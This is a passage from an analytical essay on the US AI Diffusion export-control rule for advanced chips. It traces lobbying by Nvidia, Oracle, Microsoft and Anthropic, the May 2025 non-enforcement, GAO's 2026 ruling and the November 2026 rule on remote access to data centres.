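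Huang's main evidence came from China. In the BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'*, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% during Biden's four years, and he argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Some of that fall was inevitable because the United States had banned Nvidia from selling its best products there. It is still reasonable evidence that controls can help a rival industry grow, and a larger Chinese industry might eventually export more. But Chinese buyers had domestic suppliers and a government that wanted them to use those suppliers, so the figures do not show that a buyer in India or Brazil could have found enough Chinese chips in 2025.

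### Where Oracle and Microsoft differed

Oracle's tone was the closest to Nvidia's. Glueck called the concern about diversion unfounded because supply chains were "tightly controlled", and said the universal status on offer to American cloud companies would shackle them to BIS. He objected in particular to the FedRAMP High requirement, which most commercial data centres did not meet and, in his view, had no reason to meet. When some of the rule's defenders in government said it would protect American cloud companies from foreign competition, Glueck replied that the companies did not "need a ride".

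Glueck's alternative was narrower than his language suggests. He accepted controls on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on developing frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He argued that the clusters that could train such models use too much power to hide, so the government should find out who controls them and who their customers are, and regulate those clusters. BIS was worried about the same clusters, but Oracle objected to licensing everyone else's chips in order to reach them.

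Glueck's posts also show some of what was in the unpublished drafts. In December he listed 20 trusted countries, the 18 in the final rule plus Poland and Switzerland. In January he understood that companies would have 60 days to comply, but the published rule gave them 120. After Trump took office, he renewed the argument in *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), insisting that there was "no daylight" between the technology industry and China hawks on the importance of beating China.

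Microsoft asked for much less. It wanted to abolish the caps and Tier 2 status but keep the security standards, the restrictions on how customers could use AI, and the strict requirements for data-centre operators. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve applications faster and catch smugglers. Smith repeated the request in May.

This position suited Microsoft commercially. It had data centres in many Tier 2 countries and expected to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, more than half of it in the United States. It said a solid majority of its computing power would stay there, so the rule's requirement to keep half in the country would probably not have constrained it, though the 7% limit on any one Tier 2 country might have. Removing the quantity limits while keeping demanding security standards would have let Microsoft expand and left smaller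 competitors with compliance costs that Microsoft could more easily afford. Microsoft's commercial interest in the standards does not make them a bad idea.

### The supporters' case

The rule had support from both parties in Congress. On 2 January 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP, urged Raimondo to go ahead with it, but with stricter conditions than caps alone. Their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025) proposed that no country with a Chinese military base should receive advanced American chips, and that countries hosting Huawei's cloud infrastructure should face restrictions on access to the weights of closed American models.

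The associations feared that conditions would send buyers to Huawei, whereas Congressmen Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wanted to use American technology to make Huawei less attractive. Their approach depended on buyers needing American products more than Chinese ones, a fair assumption in 2025 but one that would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, made the most detailed case in its comment of 29 April. It argued that computing power was the main constraint on Chinese AI, and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calling the embargo on high-end chips a problem. It also cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computation about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold. Epoch considered some of its estimates for individual models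 speculative.

Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to develop it would gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, denying China chips for two years could be worth some lost sales later. The associations were more concerned with who would supply the world's data centres over the long run. Someone who expects slower progress in AI has more reason to share their concern.

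Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was uneven. Its strongest example was a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic said were for DeepSeek. It also cited reporting that several smuggling networks regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. Another example was an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million in total, to China through a South Korean company. At about $226 each, they cannot have been mainly data-centre AI chips.

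The rule would have made a scheme like the one in Singapore harder, because any buyer of more than 1,700 H100s a year would have needed a licence or approved status. But smugglers could have set up several apparently unrelated companies and bought up to the limit through each. Anthropic saw this weakness and asked BIS to lower the limit, but left the choice of a new number to the government committee that reviews end users.

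Anthropic proposed two other main changes. Countries with strong security and export controls should be able to move up a tier and obtain more chips. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would commit them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Like Microsoft and TechNet, Anthropic also wanted more money for BIS. Above all, it asked the administration to keep the rule and its compliance date while making changes, because a delay would give Chinese firms time to stockpile.

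Nvidia replied to the oddest of Anthropic's examples, smugglers who hid processors in a prosthetic baby bump and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. According to Fortune, a spokesperson said that American firms should "rise to the challenge, rather than tell tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy electronics in such ways. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* noted that there were photographs of the smuggled goods. However, the woman with the false belly was carrying Intel processors, which are not AI chips. Nvidia was right that a data centre's worth of hardware is not smuggled this way, but mocking these cases did not answer the allegations from Singapore.

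Anthropic had its own commercial interest in the rule. It competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and it needs large numbers of chips, whose short supply, it told BIS, was limiting what American AI companies could do. Caps on foreign buyers could have left more chips for the American data centres it depends on. But Amazon, one of its main investors, belonged to ITI, which was campaigning against the rule.

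## From non-enforcement in May 2025 to formal repeal in November 2026

By the spring of 2025 the rule's opponents had allies in Congress. In April, Republican senators wrote to Lutnick opposing the rule. On 30 April, Republican Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin wrote to urge him to withdraw it or change its basic structure (Rep. McCormick's office, 2025). They called the rule "hastily prepared" and said it would cost American chip makers the foreign revenue that pays for their next generation of chips.

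Congressmen McCormick and Franklin repeated much of the industry's case. They warned of a vacuum that China "would eagerly fill", while the five associations had written in December of Chinese companies "eager to fill the void". They also compared the risk to America's loss of leadership in 5G, much as Oracle and Microsoft had cited Huawei's success in telecommunications. Like the associations, they did not estimate how many chips China could supply. They complained that the rule limited sales "regardless of cluster size or use case", overlooking its exceptions for small orders and many gaming cards.

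The governments of American partners and allies objected to the rule, as did industry, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule had put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies in Europe, also objected.

The Gulf states had a more immediate interest, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted data centres far larger than the country cap would allow. On 13 May 2025, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh, Nvidia announced a large chip sale to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Wanting such deals gave the administration a reason to drop the caps that didn't depend on the associations' lobbying.

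### What Commerce announced

In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

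BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- A policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS based it on its "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter can need a licence because of what it knows about how the customer will use a product.
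- Advice to companies on how to keep chips in their supply chains from being diverted.
- Guidance on Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. BIS warned that using them could violate American export controls, with penalties that include fines, loss of export privileges and imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The associations' main argument was that rationing American chips would send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and BIS's guidance on Huawei made those suppliers riskier to use. Had BIS kept the caps and issued the same warning, some buyers who reached their limit might have hesitated to buy from Huawei. By dropping the caps and issuing the warning together, the administration gave foreign buyers two reasons to choose American chips.

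BIS's stated reasons only partly match the associations' letters. Both BIS and SIA objected to the burden on companies and the treatment of allies. But BIS did not mention the prediction that buyers would turn to China, or the complaint that Biden's officials had issued the rule without first proposing it or consulting industry. The second omission is easy to understand, since BIS later replaced the rule without publishing a proposal either.

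The overlap in wording is weak evidence of influence. A shared phrase would point to a particular letter only if it were distinctive and nobody else had used it. "Second-tier status" is a natural way to describe Tier 2, and Microsoft had complained publicly about Tier 2 status in February. Nvidia, Oracle, members of Congress and foreign governments had also given officials similar reasons to drop the rule. The public text cannot show which of them mattered, though drafts of the announcement, emails or records of meetings could.

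The timing is slightly more informative. BIS made its announcement two days before the comment period closed, but SIA had filed a month early, so officials had its arguments before they decided. BIS did not cite any comments in the announcement, including SIA's.

### A rule in force but not enforced

The AI Diffusion rule remained law until BIS published another rule removing it from the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release could not repeal it. Commerce also worded the press release inconsistently, writing that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of 13 May and that it had "initiated" one in a PDF dated 12 May.

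In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both chambers and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule.

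GAO answered on 12 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treated the planned repeal and the decision not to enforce as separate matters. The repeal was only a plan, so there was nothing yet for Congress to review. The decision not to enforce was already in effect. It applied to every company the export rule covered, governed future conduct, and changed policy, so it met the legal definition of a rule. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

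One of Commerce's two main arguments against this conclusion was that the press release was only the first step in a process and therefore not a final action. It relied on a test from *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 federal appeals court decision. GAO replied that the court had been deciding when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress can review what the agency does. GAO also found nothing provisional about the order to stop enforcing the rule, which Commerce had not issued as a draft or opened for comment.

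Commerce also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, which agencies can usually do without involving Congress. It cited decisions in which GAO had exempted two immigration actions from review. One was a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, and the other was the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico while they awaited hearings. GAO said those cases were different because immigration law, and the migrants' rights under it, had stayed the same.

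This is the hardest part of GAO's reasoning to defend, because the AI Diffusion rule had also stayed the same on paper. GAO had once exempted a student-loan policy under which the Education Department delayed penalties for missed payments. But those borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accruing, and the penalties would return after 12 months. Commerce, by contrast, never intended to resume enforcement, so an exporter could ship chips to Poland assuming it would never need the licence. Commerce had also weakened its claim that the policy was an internal matter by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

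The Senate printed the decision in its record on 18 May (congress.wiki, 2026). The decision had little practical force because GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule, and Trump could have vetoed any resolution rejecting his own administration's policy. But it confirmed that exporters were in an awkward position, since the rule was legally in effect and their only protection from it was a press release. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

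### The withdrawn draft and the guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

BIS had tried to settle the matter on 26 February 2026, when it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations before publication, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. BIS was already planning in 2025 to keep some of Biden's AI Diffusion rule. Its regulatory agenda that year described this project as a plan to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad.

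BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, after about two weeks, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The reason is unclear. Two months later, GAO wrote that it knew of no steps Commerce had taken towards repeal. GAO may have meant only public steps, since it cited the general law on notice and comment. The 2018 Act exempted BIS from that procedure.

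Non-enforcement had also created uncertainty about a control that the administration wanted to keep, the November 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion rule had moved this requirement from its own section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, exporters began asking whether the older requirement had gone too.

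BIS answered on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, which predated the AI Diffusion rule, and that non-enforcement had never covered sales to these companies. It added that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) likewise treated the 2023 requirement as fully in force.

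Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and relayed a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. The 18-month figure is too high, because the guidance came about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement, when even the AI Diffusion rule was less than 17 months old.

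The texts give some support to both sides. BIS had criticised "new requirements" in its 2025 announcement, and the control on Chinese-owned buyers was not new. But Kessler's instruction covered the whole AI Diffusion rule, which by then included the control on the most powerful chips. GAO had called non-enforcement a "blanket" policy less than three weeks before the guidance. An exporter could have misread BIS's position in good faith, and one that wanted to sell to Chinese subsidiaries had a convenient excuse. None of this shows how many chips, if any, Chinese companies bought as a result.

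A prompt repeal could have avoided the confusion by restoring the 2023 requirement. The associations had asked for the rule to be reconsidered or replaced, but for the first year they had a regulation that exporters could not follow or safely ignore.

### What the November 2026 rule repealed and kept

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026 as another interim final rule, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS normally writes export controls itself. The text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as a presidential order requires.

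BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, on which the country caps depended. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed several licence exceptions and the controls on model weights. Ordinary buyers in countries such as Poland and India therefore need no licence, and those countries no longer face a cap on chip imports.

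Some Tier 2 countries still face licence requirements after the repeal. BIS restored the requirements that had applied before January 2025 to certain groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Gulf states are not subject to the caps, but they still need US approval for large purchases.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion rule, including the manufacturing exception that TechNet had asked Lutnick to preserve. The exception may now matter more to chip packagers in Malaysia, because BIS added a licence requirement for that country.

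The other was the worldwide reach of the foreign-made-product rule, which applies American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Without this rule, BIS would have much less control over a shipment from Taiwan that never passed through the United States. Biden's officials had extended the rule to every destination. The Trump administration needed something similar because its new control on data centres also applies everywhere.

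### New licences for data centres and five countries

The new control targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is less than half the yearly limit for small orders under the AI Diffusion rule. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

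Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the control hard to avoid. An operator must add up the computing power it provides across data centres that are networked to work as one, so it cannot escape the control by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two of them. The control also covers changes of use, so an operator in Thailand that bought chips for local customers will need a licence if it later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

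*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the targets as data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The text of the rule is broader and can cover a data centre in Germany or Japan if its customers are Chinese.

This considerably changed American policy. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Biden's officials had addressed the problem indirectly, by limiting who could build large clusters and what buyers could rent out. The new rule directly regulates remote access, which SIA had pointed out to BIS in April 2025, and puts much of the burden on data-centre operators.

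However, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. That fits a trend described in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), in which Washington has increasingly used export controls for foreign policy as well as national security.

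Companies that are headquartered in the US or have an American parent do not need the new licences in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. SIA had objected to a similar advantage for large American cloud providers in the AI Diffusion rule, but the new exemption is also open to smaller American companies.

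In the document that removed the caps, BIS also tightened other controls, including the foundry rule, which SIA had criticised in its 2025 comments. The rule presumes that advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, and the change left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement.

The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) connected the resignation to his relationship with a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed who was suspected of being a Chinese government agent. Megaspeed said it took complying with American export controls "extremely seriously". Johnson cited reports that the former executive had helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between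 Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The allegations are unproven, but they concern the kind of diversion for which Huang had said in May 2025 there was no evidence.

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing but is unlikely to explain most of its contents. Officials could hardly have written 132 pages in four days. BIS had been promising the repeal for 18 months, and Wiley called the rule "long-awaited".

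BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies consider raising concerns through their trade associations, and identified the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as issues worth contesting.
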